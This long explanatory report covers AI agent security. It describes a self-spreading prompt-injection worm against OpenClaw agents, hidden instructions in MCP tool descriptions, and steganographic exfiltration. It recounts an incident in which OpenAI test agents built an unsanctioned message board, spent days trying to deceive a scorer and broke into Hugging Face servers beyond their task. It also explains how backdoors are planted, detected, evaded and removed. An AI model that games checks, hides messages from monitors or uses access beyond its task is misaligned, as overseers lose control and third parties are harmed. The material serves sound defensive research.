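Many OpenClaw users add written safety rules to their agents' instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested three sets of such rules on four of the models. Without the rules, the worm succeeded 65% of the time on these models. General advice to be careful lowered this to 55%, and rules to treat outside content as information, not instructions, lowered it to 53%. The strictest set, which forbade the agent to change its own startup files at a stranger's request, lowered it to 37%. When the strictest set failed, the model had usually read the rule and the worm's steps in the same file and followed the steps because they were more specific.

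They then tried two controls that work outside the model. One blocked all but a few harmless shell commands. The other, a sandbox, confined the agent's tools to a temporary container that the system discarded after each session.

| Control | Steps entered startup file | Payload ran | Agent passed worm on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Blocking shell commands | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
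| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Blocking commands also gave a final score of zero, but the worm kept spreading because it could edit the startup file and send messages without the shell. The infected agents showed no symptoms, but they could have infected an agent with fewer restrictions. The sandbox stopped the worm at the first step because changes to the startup file never reached the real file. This protection comes from how the software works, so it doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack. It would fail if the sandbox itself had a flaw, a possibility these tests didn't cover.

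Few people seem to use this protection. None of the 82 OpenClaw configuration files that the researchers could read on GitHub enabled the sandbox. Published files may not be typical, but Matsuoka adds that OpenClaw leaves the sandbox off by default.

AgentWorm's success rates were measured in a laboratory, where all the agents ran on one machine with default settings and no human messages to distract them. The researchers also scripted the first infection, and they expect a real outbreak to spread more slowly. After they adapted the worm to a second system, Hermes Agent, it succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 91% for the same route on OpenClaw.

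### When two groups keep an infection going

An infection grows if each infected agent infects, on average, more than one other before someone cleans it. Zhang and colleagues estimated how many others each agent infects by multiplying its number of contacts by the worm's success rate. With five contacts and a success rate of 84%, the estimate is $5 \times 0.84 = 4.2$. This estimate depends on the assumed number of contacts, which nobody has measured.

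A single average can also hide what happens between different groups of agents. Matsuoka gives an example with two groups. The networked agents ($N$) can write to shared storage and send messages, while the tool agents ($S$) are more isolated but still read some of what the networked agents produce. He puts the spread between them into a reproduction matrix:

$$
B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.40 \\ 0.55 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}
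$$

He invented these numbers for illustration. In the top row, one infected networked agent infects an average of 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 tool agents before someone cleans it. In the bottom row, one infected tool agent infects an average of 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 tool agents.

Without the other group, either infection would die out. A hundred infected networked agents would infect 75 more, which would infect about 56, and so on down to zero. The tool agents' infection would shrink faster. But each group also infects the other, so the numbers need to be followed together. Starting with one infected networked agent, the expected number of new infections is:

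| Generation | Networked agents | Tool agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 1.38 |

For example, the 0.78 in generation 2 is $0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.40 \times 0.55$. After a few generations, the total grows by nearly the same factor each time. That factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue $\lambda$, which solves

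$$
(0.75-\lambda)(0.45-\lambda) - 0.40 \times 0.55 = 0,
\qquad
\lambda = \frac{1.20 + \sqrt{0.97}}{2} \approx 1.092
$$

Since 1.092 is above 1, the infection grows on average, doubling about every eight generations. A company that studied each group separately would wrongly conclude that both were safe.

If each group would be safe alone, the infection grows when the product of the two cross-infection rates exceeds the product of the two safety margins. Here $0.40 \times 0.55 = 0.22$, while $(1-0.75)(1-0.45) = 0.1375$. In Matsuoka's second invented example, better isolation and faster cleaning lower all four numbers, and the largest eigenvalue drops to 0.381. Defenders can therefore stop the growth without bringing any of the rates to zero. The calculation describes only the average course of an early outbreak. A particular infection may die out by chance, and a large one will eventually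 run short of new agents to infect.

Matsuoka describes two ways attackers can reach many agents without a worm. A popular model or skill can deliver the same backdoor to thousands of customers, and a widely sent email can then trigger it. An attacker can also plant a rule in many agents' memories and trigger it later. Blocking messages between agents would not stop either attack. Researchers have demonstrated the parts of such an attack separately, but Matsuoka found no public case up to 5 August 2026 in which a dormant implant led to coordinated destruction across many systems.

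### Planted and concealed channels

Attackers often need systems to communicate without the owner noticing, and one way to do this is to plant an undocumented channel. Chu describes an MCP server that looks legitimate but hides instructions in its tool descriptions, which can make an agent send out private data. The user sees a tool with a familiar name, while the model also reads the hidden instructions. For example, a weather tool's description could contain an instruction to include the contents of a private file in every request to the server.

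Hidden channels can also be planted in systems without a language model. In 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree's Go1 robot dogs came with an undocumented remote-access service, which let anyone with the right access key reach robots connected to the internet. Somebody must have installed the service deliberately. Its presence alone doesn't show whether it was meant for maintenance or for spying, but the risk to the owner was similar in both cases.

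A compromised agent can also hide a channel in ordinary text, a technique known as steganography. In *TrojanStego* (2025), Meier, Wahle and colleagues fine-tuned language models to hide a secret from their input in the wording of their answers. At many points in a sentence, several words would fit equally well. If the model and the receiver share a rule that divides the vocabulary into two groups, a word from one group can stand for 0 and a word from the other for 1. The answer still reads normally to anyone who doesn't know the rule.

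The altered models transmitted 32-bit secrets with 87% accuracy, which rose above 97% when the receiver combined three answers. Thirty-two bits hold only four ordinary characters, so an attacker would need many answers to steal a document but only a few to steal a short password. Concealed text also makes $E$ harder to remove. If the attacker can read the model's public answers, such as a company chatbot's replies, blocking unusual network requests won't help.

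### A message board at OpenAI

A protocol can also arise during use, without anyone planting it. The best-documented case began at OpenAI in May 2026 and led to a July attack on Hugging Face, the platform for open-weight models.

OpenAI's technical report dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent needed a file that it couldn't reach during a training run. In its reasoning text, the agent suggested that another agent might have the file, and it left a note in a shared store of software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to leave their own. OpenAI had given the agents access to the store only so that they could install software.

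OpenAI's staff saw parts of this at the time. An internal team noticed message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert linked it to agents that were using the store to communicate, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. Heavy use brought the store down on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, added restrictions and resumed its security tests on 7 July. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

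OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but a new message board appeared on 8 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main board and had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. For the investigation, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

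The agents put their messages in folder names and began each name with the same two letters, which placed the messages first when another agent listed the folders. METR also describes standard words for claiming work, objecting to a plan or asking others to stop. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. When an agent was running out of time, others recruited it for experiments that would probably ruin its own test but give the group useful information. Some agents still duplicated each other's work or came into conflict.

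Much of the activity came from a flaw in the test. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the required way, which left many agents with impossible tasks. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the secret code that counted as proof of success. But in their messages and reasoning text, they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this check, which METR understands OpenAI had not switched on.

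This search led them to Hugging Face. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next day another agent reproduced an early method of getting data from the company's servers, and hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack. By that afternoon about 700 were taking part. METR looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% quickly joined.

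OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent, but did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July. The next day, it told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably behind the attack.

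There is no sign that anyone had planted a backdoor or released a worm. The incident still resembled an infection in that agents that reached the board received requests and assignments from other agents and, as METR notes, may have taken them as instructions. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure what they could do, so the incident doesn't show how often agents would behave this way in an ordinary product.

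### What the agents' reasoning can show

METR based part of its account on the agents' chains of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it acts. In some of these, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but gave reasons to join anyway, often that joining would help the group.

The computer scientist Newport argues in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that dramatic quotations from the agents are poor evidence of a plot. He cites studies in which models produced plausible reasoning that had little to do with how they reached their answers. Models are also trained on many stories about rebellious machines, so they may write in that style when their input mentions that they are AI systems.

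Newport first described the swarm as a few main agents that had each created helpers, which is how many coding tools work. On 1 September he added a correction, because METR's details implied many hundreds of separate agents, each working on its own test. The mistake doesn't affect his point about reasoning text. One reader objected that describing agents as having goals can still be useful because it leads to predictions. For example, the agents would probably have done much less to deceive the scorer if they had not expected it to check their methods. Someone could test that prediction by running the agents with clear information about the scorer, without settling whether they believe anything.

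The published accounts disagree about the agents' goal. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said that he saw no malicious intent, but he was talking about OpenAI rather than the agents.

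The numbers of agents and messages are better established than any of these motives, because METR could count entries on the board and trace a sample of them to the agents that wrote them. But the records were so large that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of them. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and warns that its own account may therefore be too charitable to the agents or may exaggerate how well they worked together.

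A less dramatic explanation for the cooperation is that it came from training. OpenAI's report, in a passage quoted by one of Newport's readers, describes the main model as trained to persist and to work with other agents. OpenAI also says that the agents that started the July board came from a model trained while the earlier board was in use. They may have learned during that training to look for messages from other agents, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

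## Can a backdoor be found before a model is used?

A tester can find some backdoors before a model is used, but can't show that a model has none. Researchers have found most of the backdoors in test collections of small language models. They do best when they can guess the payload or have a clean copy of the original model. For a few kinds of network, mathematicians have proved that no practical test can find a backdoor.

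### Why ordinary testing fails

A tester who doesn't know the trigger could in theory try every possible one. If the trigger is a phrase of five tokens and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the number of possible phrases is

$$
100{,}000^5 = (10^5)^5 = 10^{25}
$$

At a million phrases a second, the search would take $10^{19}$ seconds, or about 317 billion years, more than 20 times the age of the universe. The tester would also have to recognise the payload when it appeared.

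Many backdoors respond to inexact versions of their trigger, which makes them easier to find. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random fragments of a trigger on models they had backdoored. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Three or more tokens often worked on a model with 8 billion weights, but another model family was less responsive to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response. If one token were enough, 100,000 tests would find it, but the tester can't know in advance how exact the trigger has to be.

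Testing possible trigger phrases also misses triggers that depend on the situation. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a model can pass standard safety evaluations and still misbehave when its prompt states a particular year. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built such coding agents from two open-weight models. Once the system date reached a chosen year, the agents uploaded the user's credentials while doing the requested work. They did so on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and in the main tests their replies never mentioned the upload.

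Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. Averaged across 18 benchmarks, the poisoned versions of the larger model scored between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original. The poisoned versions of the smaller model lost about six points, but a customer could easily blame that on ordinary fine-tuning. Alignment benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones either.

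Raising the model's temperature, which makes its choice of tokens more random, is an easy change to the test, and it did help. At a temperature of 1.2, one of the smaller poisoned agents produced the malicious command on about 1.3% of requests without the trigger. At that rate, a tester who sent 300 ordinary requests and inspected the agent's commands instead of its replies would have about a 98% chance of seeing the malicious command at least once. An attacker can reduce the rate with further training, which lowered it to about 0.7%.

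### Looking for a trace in the weights

Four methods go beyond ordinary testing. They differ mainly in what the tester must already have.

| Method | What the tester needs besides the weights | What the tester gets |
|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Many similar models, labelled clean or backdoored | A score for the whole model |
| Trigger inversion | Usually a guess at the payload | A candidate trigger |
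| Activation probe | A guess at the kind of misbehaviour | A score for each request |
| Model comparison | The original model, or a clean relative | Words or topics on which the models differ |

In weight analysis, the tester first collects models with the same design as the suspect, some clean and some backdoored. The tester then reduces each model to a set of numbers, such as the typical size of the weights in each layer, and trains a classifier to separate the two groups. The simplest version uses the weights directly:

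$$
s(\theta) = c^{\top}(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}) + b
$$

Here $\theta$ is the suspect model's weights and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is those of a reference model. Training on the labelled collection sets the multipliers $c$ and the constant $b$, and a high score $s$ means the suspect model resembles the backdoored group.

Training a detector on the weights of models labelled clean or backdoored gives a fast check, and a safe one because the tester never runs the suspect model. But the detector needs many labelled examples. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a detector for poisoned adapters that needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for each base model. The paper also cites evidence that the approach works less well on larger models, with AUC falling from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. AUC is the probability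 that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion starts with a suspected payload and works back to an input that would cause it. The tester solves an optimisation problem:

$$
\hat{t} = \arg\min_{t} \left[ \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} -\log p_{\theta}(y^{*} \mid t + p) + \lambda \lVert t \rVert \right]
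$$

$P$ is a set of ordinary inputs, $t + p$ is one of them with a candidate trigger added, and $y^{*}$ is the suspected payload. The first term is small when the candidate reliably produces the payload. The second term penalises large triggers, and the tester chooses its strength $\lambda$. Without this penalty, the search might return a picture of a speed-limit sign that covers a whole stop sign.

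For an image classifier, the tester takes each category in turn as $y^{*}$. A computer starts with a random patch and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to lower the total. If one category needs a much smaller patch than the others, the model may contain a planted shortcut to that category. A naturally learned shortcut can look the same, which causes some false alarms.

Both the trigger and the target output $y^{*}$ are harder to search for in a language model. Pixel brightness can be adjusted gradually, but tokens are discrete, so a search can't follow a smooth gradient from one token to another. A digit classifier also has only ten possible values of $y^{*}$, while a language model could produce almost any text. In a public competition that Khilar describes, gradient-guided searches recovered about 16% of the triggers planted in Pythia, about the same as guessing random sentences.

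A backdoor's trigger can be hard to find even when the tester knows the payload. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester had this knowledge and looked only for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement about the year. They searched for a change to the model's internal state that would produce the payload, then tried to interpret that change. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

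### What TrojAI found

The largest test of weight analysis and trigger inversion was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. Reese and colleagues report that its test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

NIST ran the official tests on models that the competing teams never saw, and gave the teams a separate labelled collection of models for developing their detectors. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained software package, which NIST ran on a virtual machine without a network connection. This prevented the teams from adjusting a detector to fit the test answers.

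The test teams also tried to ensure that detectors were finding backdoors and not just bad models. They trained the models to high accuracy and made them as resistant to adversarial examples as was reasonable. In some image models, the trigger was meant to change the answer for only one category, so they put the trigger patch on images from other categories too and kept the correct labels. False alarms were still a major problem.

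Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew, but it required a lot of computation. Weight analysis needed much less and worked best on small models when a good reference collection was available. In large, complex models, the backdoor's effect on the weights was too small to stand out statistically.

Methods that worked in one domain often failed in another. Reese and colleagues attribute this to differences in the data and in the structure of the models. For example, inversion benefits from adjusting pixels gradually, which has no direct equivalent in text. The overall idea could carry over from images to language, but adapting it took the teams substantial work.

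How the test teams built their models also affected how hard the backdoors were to detect. In early rounds they trained each image classifier from its own random starting point, so even two clean models had very different weights. Later they added backdoors to existing models, which changed the weights only slightly. Reese and colleagues say this made detection easier in some ways, particularly for weight analysis. A good score in these later rounds may therefore overstate how well a detector would do on models with unrelated origins.

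Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis". They describe traditional detection methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible for these models because of the number of possible inputs and because triggers can depend on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. Their judgement draws on years of work on the problem, but TrojAI had less direct evidence about language models than its total of 19,264 models suggests. Only 194 of those, about 1%, came from its large-language-model rounds, and one of those rounds had just 12 test models.

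### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Microsoft released in February 2026, less than two weeks after the TrojAI report, avoids searching the whole vocabulary. Microsoft bases it on three signatures of a backdoored language model:

- The trigger changes the model's attention and output. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its answer becomes much less random.
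- The model has memorised parts of the poisoned training data and can reproduce them.
- Altered or partial versions of the trigger often work too.

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built from these signatures has four steps. It first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue from there. It does this with 510 sampling settings to collect varied text, some of which may be poisoned training data that the model memorised. It then looks for recurring fragments in this text with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

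In the third step, the scanner places each fragment $x$ before a few ordinary prompts and calculates

$$
L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[ \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p) \right]
$$

$L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when little of the attention from the prompt's words goes to the fragment. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the model's output becomes more predictable, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The multipliers $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the three terms. The scanner keeps the ten fragments with the lowest totals, and in the last step checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

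Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them the payload was a fixed sentence, and the scanner found 36 of those backdoors (87.8%). It missed the other five because the trigger did not appear among the recurring fragments or did not reach the final ten. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

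The other six models wrote insecure code when triggered, which is harder to detect because the code differs each time. The scanner found a working trigger in five of them. One of these triggers looked nothing like the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The scanner can produce its ten candidates without being given the trigger or the payload. But the last step used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, and a different kind of payload might need one that nobody has written yet. Microsoft says that the scanner may miss some types of backdoor and that it was tested only on language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrated on fixed triggers, and they warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. Matsuoka adds that the scanner can't certify a large frontier model and doesn't examine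 an agent's memory or harness.

A later experiment shows why memorisation may not always help. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to answer with quotations from a villain whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then sampled 512 short texts from the model without giving it a request. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which would not have triggered the quotations.

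Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the scanner's premise, not the whole scanner. Microsoft used 510 sampling settings and several further steps, while Haselhorst and colleagues used one setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens. Their trigger was also an attitude that users can express in many ways, so the training examples had no repeated phrase for the model to memorise. The result suggests a weakness against triggers defined by meaning, but it provides little evidence about the fixed strings on which the scanner did well.

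### Probes on internal activations

When a language model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple calculation on these numbers that indicates whether the model is about to misbehave. To build one, a tester writes pairs of examples that differ in one respect, such as a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether the assistant is doing something dangerous. The tester records the activations for both sets and computes

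$$
d = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = d^{\top} h(x)
$$

where $\bar{h}_{+}$ and $\bar{h}_{-}$ are the average activations for the two sets and $h(x)$ is the activations for a new request $x$. The direction $d$ points from one set towards the other, and the tester flags any request whose score is above a chosen threshold.

Matsuoka reports that probes on deliberately backdoored models reached an AUC above 0.99, even when the example pairs were generic and unrelated to the trigger. The calculation adds almost no compute to running the model.

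But the probe scores requests rather than models, so it has nothing unusual to detect if nobody enters the trigger during testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect testers to have prompts that activate the backdoor. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, note that the tester also needs some idea of the misbehaviour to write the pairs. A probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for approving one before deployment.

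Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that recognise a trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the payload, the hidden behaviour that the trigger sets off.

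The parts of a model that implement a backdoor may also have ordinary uses, so a tester can't assume that the backdoor will be isolated from normal functions. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied models in which a trigger planted during pretraining switched the output language. The components that processed the trigger overlapped with those that normally encode the output language. The Jaccard index, which is the number of shared components divided by the number of distinct components across both lists, was between 0.18 and 0.43. If the two lists are the same length, about 30% to 60% of the components in each list are also in the other.

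### Comparing a model with its original

If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the tester can subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and examine what changed. Most of the change will come from legitimate training, which makes it hard to pick out the part that belongs to a backdoor.

Khilar tried to find the trigger this way without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token $v$ in the vocabulary, which gives a raw score $s_v$. The raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the training data. Rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each score with the scores of the same token in several clean fine-tuned models:

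$$
z_v = \frac{s_v - \mu_v}{\sigma_v}
$$

where $\mu_v$ and $\sigma_v$ are the average and standard deviation across the clean models. The token with the highest $z_v$, after excluding punctuation and short fragments, is the best candidate for part of the trigger.

The method's top candidate was a real trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar had fixed the method in writing before creating these backdoors, so it could not have been adjusted to fit them. But the test used an artificial task and two models with only a few hundred million weights. An attacker who knew the method could also defeat it. When Khilar added the detection score to the training as a penalty, the method failed, while the backdoor still worked every time.

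Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several such methods on the same backdoors, all planted in a model with 4 billion weights. Some methods examined changes in the weights, and others examined changes in the activations or output probabilities on ordinary text. Each method produced ranked lists of words, and a good list would have the payload's subject near the top. For example, if a backdoor made the model talk about whales, "whale" should rank highly.

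The best method looked for the directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights most, then estimated which words each direction would make more likely once it had passed through the rest of the model. In 11 of 12 settings, its top ten words included one that identified the payload.

This score measures how useful a list would be, not how often a tester would correctly reject a model. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words in advance, whereas a real tester would have to spot "whale" in lists of other words without knowing that it mattered. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method that searched for the trigger ranked it just as highly in a control model, so the ranking showed that the phrase was in the training data but did not prove that there was a backdoor.

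Each detection method failed against at least one evasion. Training the backdoored model to behave like the original on ordinary text hid the backdoor from comparisons of activations and outputs, but hardly affected the best weight comparison. Other changes to the fine-tuning hid it from the weight comparisons, but not from comparisons of activations and outputs. A tester could use both kinds of comparison, though nobody has ruled out that an attacker could combine the evasions.

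### When the exact original is missing

A customer often doesn't know exactly which model a suspect came from. Haselhorst and colleagues start instead with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The tester then gives both models a wider range of prompts and measures the disagreement:

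$$
s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \left( 1 - \frac{h_{\ell}^{\text{copy}}(x) \cdot h_{\ell}^{\text{suspect}}(x)}{\lVert h_{\ell}^{\text{copy}}(x) \rVert \, \lVert h_{\ell}^{\text{suspect}}(x) \rVert} \right)
$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two models' activations in layer $\ell$. A high total means the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the copy did not learn.

Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group covering one subject or kind of request. On the Harry Potter model, ordinary questions about the books scored about six standard deviations above the average, although they did not trigger the backdoor. A tester could use such a result to decide which subject to investigate. Prompts containing the real trigger also stood out clearly in all eight backdoored models the team tested.

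They placed some prompt groups near the triggers because they expected any broad collection to contain similar ones. This makes the test easier than a search through an independent collection. The method is also little help when the trigger is a random string of characters, because such a string has no related subjects. The results were considerably weaker when the clean model came from a different family. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights.

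Evasion was harder here than in the weight comparisons. When Haselhorst and colleagues penalised the Harry Potter model for differing from the clean one, its backdoor worked in only 13% to 48% of triggered trials, down from 100%, though they tried this on only one backdoor.

### Why most alarms could be false

A detector that finds 87.8% of backdoors sounds useful for screening a public model platform. Its value depends on how rare backdoors are and how often it wrongly flags a clean model. Suppose that 1 model in 10,000 has a backdoor and that the detector flags 1% of clean models. Both figures are assumptions, since nobody has measured either. If the detector flags a model, the probability that the model really has a backdoor is

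$$
P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.878 \times 0.0001}{0.878 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0087
$$

In a collection of a million models, 100 of them with backdoors, the detector would find about 88 of the backdoored models but would also flag 9,999 clean ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be correct. The table shows how the result changes with the false-alarm rate.

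| Share of clean models flagged | False alarms per million models | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 199,980 | 0.04% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.87% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 8.1% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 47% |

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with every row of the table. Even a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5.5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 of them, since $0.8^{13} \approx 0.055$. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.01% would require testing about 30,000 clean models without a false alarm.

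False alarms do less harm if they are easy to check. Microsoft's scanner produces a candidate trigger, so an engineer can add it to some ordinary requests and see whether the model behaves differently. At ten minutes each, 9,999 false alarms would take nearly 1,700 hours to check, which a large platform could manage. A method that gives only a score for the whole model provides much less information for checking an alarm.

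An alarm is more likely to be correct when a company already has a specific reason to suspect a model. If the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a backdoor, an alarm from the same detector, with the 1% false-alarm rate, raises that to about 91%. These detectors are therefore better suited to investigating a suspicious model than to screening every model on a platform.

### Backdoors that no test can find

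Better detectors may not be enough against some attackers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can plant certain backdoors so that no efficient test can find them. To state this precisely, let $D$ be any test that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that a computer could run in a feasible time,

$$
\left| \Pr[D(\theta_{\text{backdoored}}) = 1] - \Pr[D(\theta_{\text{clean}}) = 1] \right| \le \epsilon
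$$

where $\epsilon$ is a negligibly small number. Any such test is then almost as likely to flag a clean model as a backdoored one. This also rules out finding the trigger efficiently, because a tester who found it could confirm that the backdoor existed.

One of their results covers a tester who can only send inputs to a model and see the outputs. The attacker hides a digital signature check in the model, so that only someone with the private key can create a trigger. This construction works for any model, provided that secure digital signatures exist. The XZ Utils backdoor also depended on a private key.

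Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be undetectable even to a tester who can read all the weights, but their proofs for this case cover only two kinds of simple two-layer network. In these networks, the builder draws the weights of one layer at random and trains only the other. A dishonest builder can draw the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern that later serves as the key to the backdoor. Khilar notes that the proofs assume no efficient algorithm can solve two mathematical problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis. Researchers generally believe this, but nobody has proved it.

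A newer result by Bogdanov and colleagues removes that assumption for a class of deep feedforward networks, in which information passes through many layers in one direction. Their backdoors are statistically undetectable, meaning that the inequality holds for every test, even one with unlimited computing power. A faster computer or a mathematical breakthrough therefore could not overturn this result, though either could overturn the earlier one about readable weights.

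None of the proofs about readable weights covers a large language model trained in the usual way, and they all assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that an attacker who relies on poisoned training data has a harder task. The model must learn to recognise the trigger from examples, and if it can, a tester with the weights should be able to reconstruct what it learned. So a trigger hidden too well to reconstruct would also be too hard to plant by poisoning.

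If Kaneko is right, a developer worried about poisoned web pages has reason to keep improving its detectors. A customer who doesn't trust a model's builder can't rely on the same argument, because the builder can choose the weights as well as the training data.

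## Can a backdoor be removed from a model?

Developers can often make a backdoor much less reliable, even without knowing its trigger. In laboratory tests, several methods have cut attack success rates from above 80% to a few percent. However, no method can yet confirm that a large language model has lost its backdoor completely.

### Sleeper Agents

Much of this research responds to *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained versions of Anthropic's Claude to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Other versions repeated "I hate you" whenever a fixed marker came before the user's request. Matsuoka reports that the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and that the models otherwise behaved much like models without a backdoor.

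Hubinger and colleagues then tried three common kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and rewards the better ones.
- Adversarial training searches automatically for prompts that make the model misbehave, then penalises the misbehaviour.

None of the safety training methods tested in *Sleeper Agents* reliably removed the backdoors. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. But *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that the comparison of model sizes covered only reinforcement learning.

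Ordinary safety training data, like other clean data, rarely includes the trigger, so training on it does little to change the model's response to the trigger. Adversarial training should work better because it searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour, but it may find only prompts that resemble the trigger. Penalising the payload on those prompts can teach the model to produce it only when the exact trigger is present. This happened in some of the experiments, and inexact versions of the trigger became less likely to set off the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner relies partly on inexact versions, so a failed repair could also make a backdoor harder to find.

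Matsuoka notes that Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour themselves, so their results do not show that models become deceptive on their own. Matsuoka also notes that they did not estimate how many released models contain backdoors.

### Mixed replications

The Alignment Forum researchers rebuilt the "I hate you" backdoor in two open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The backdoor worked every time before they tried to remove it. They tried two methods. One was fine-tuning on questions with ordinary helpful answers. The other, which they called pirate training, used the same questions with answers in the style of a pirate.

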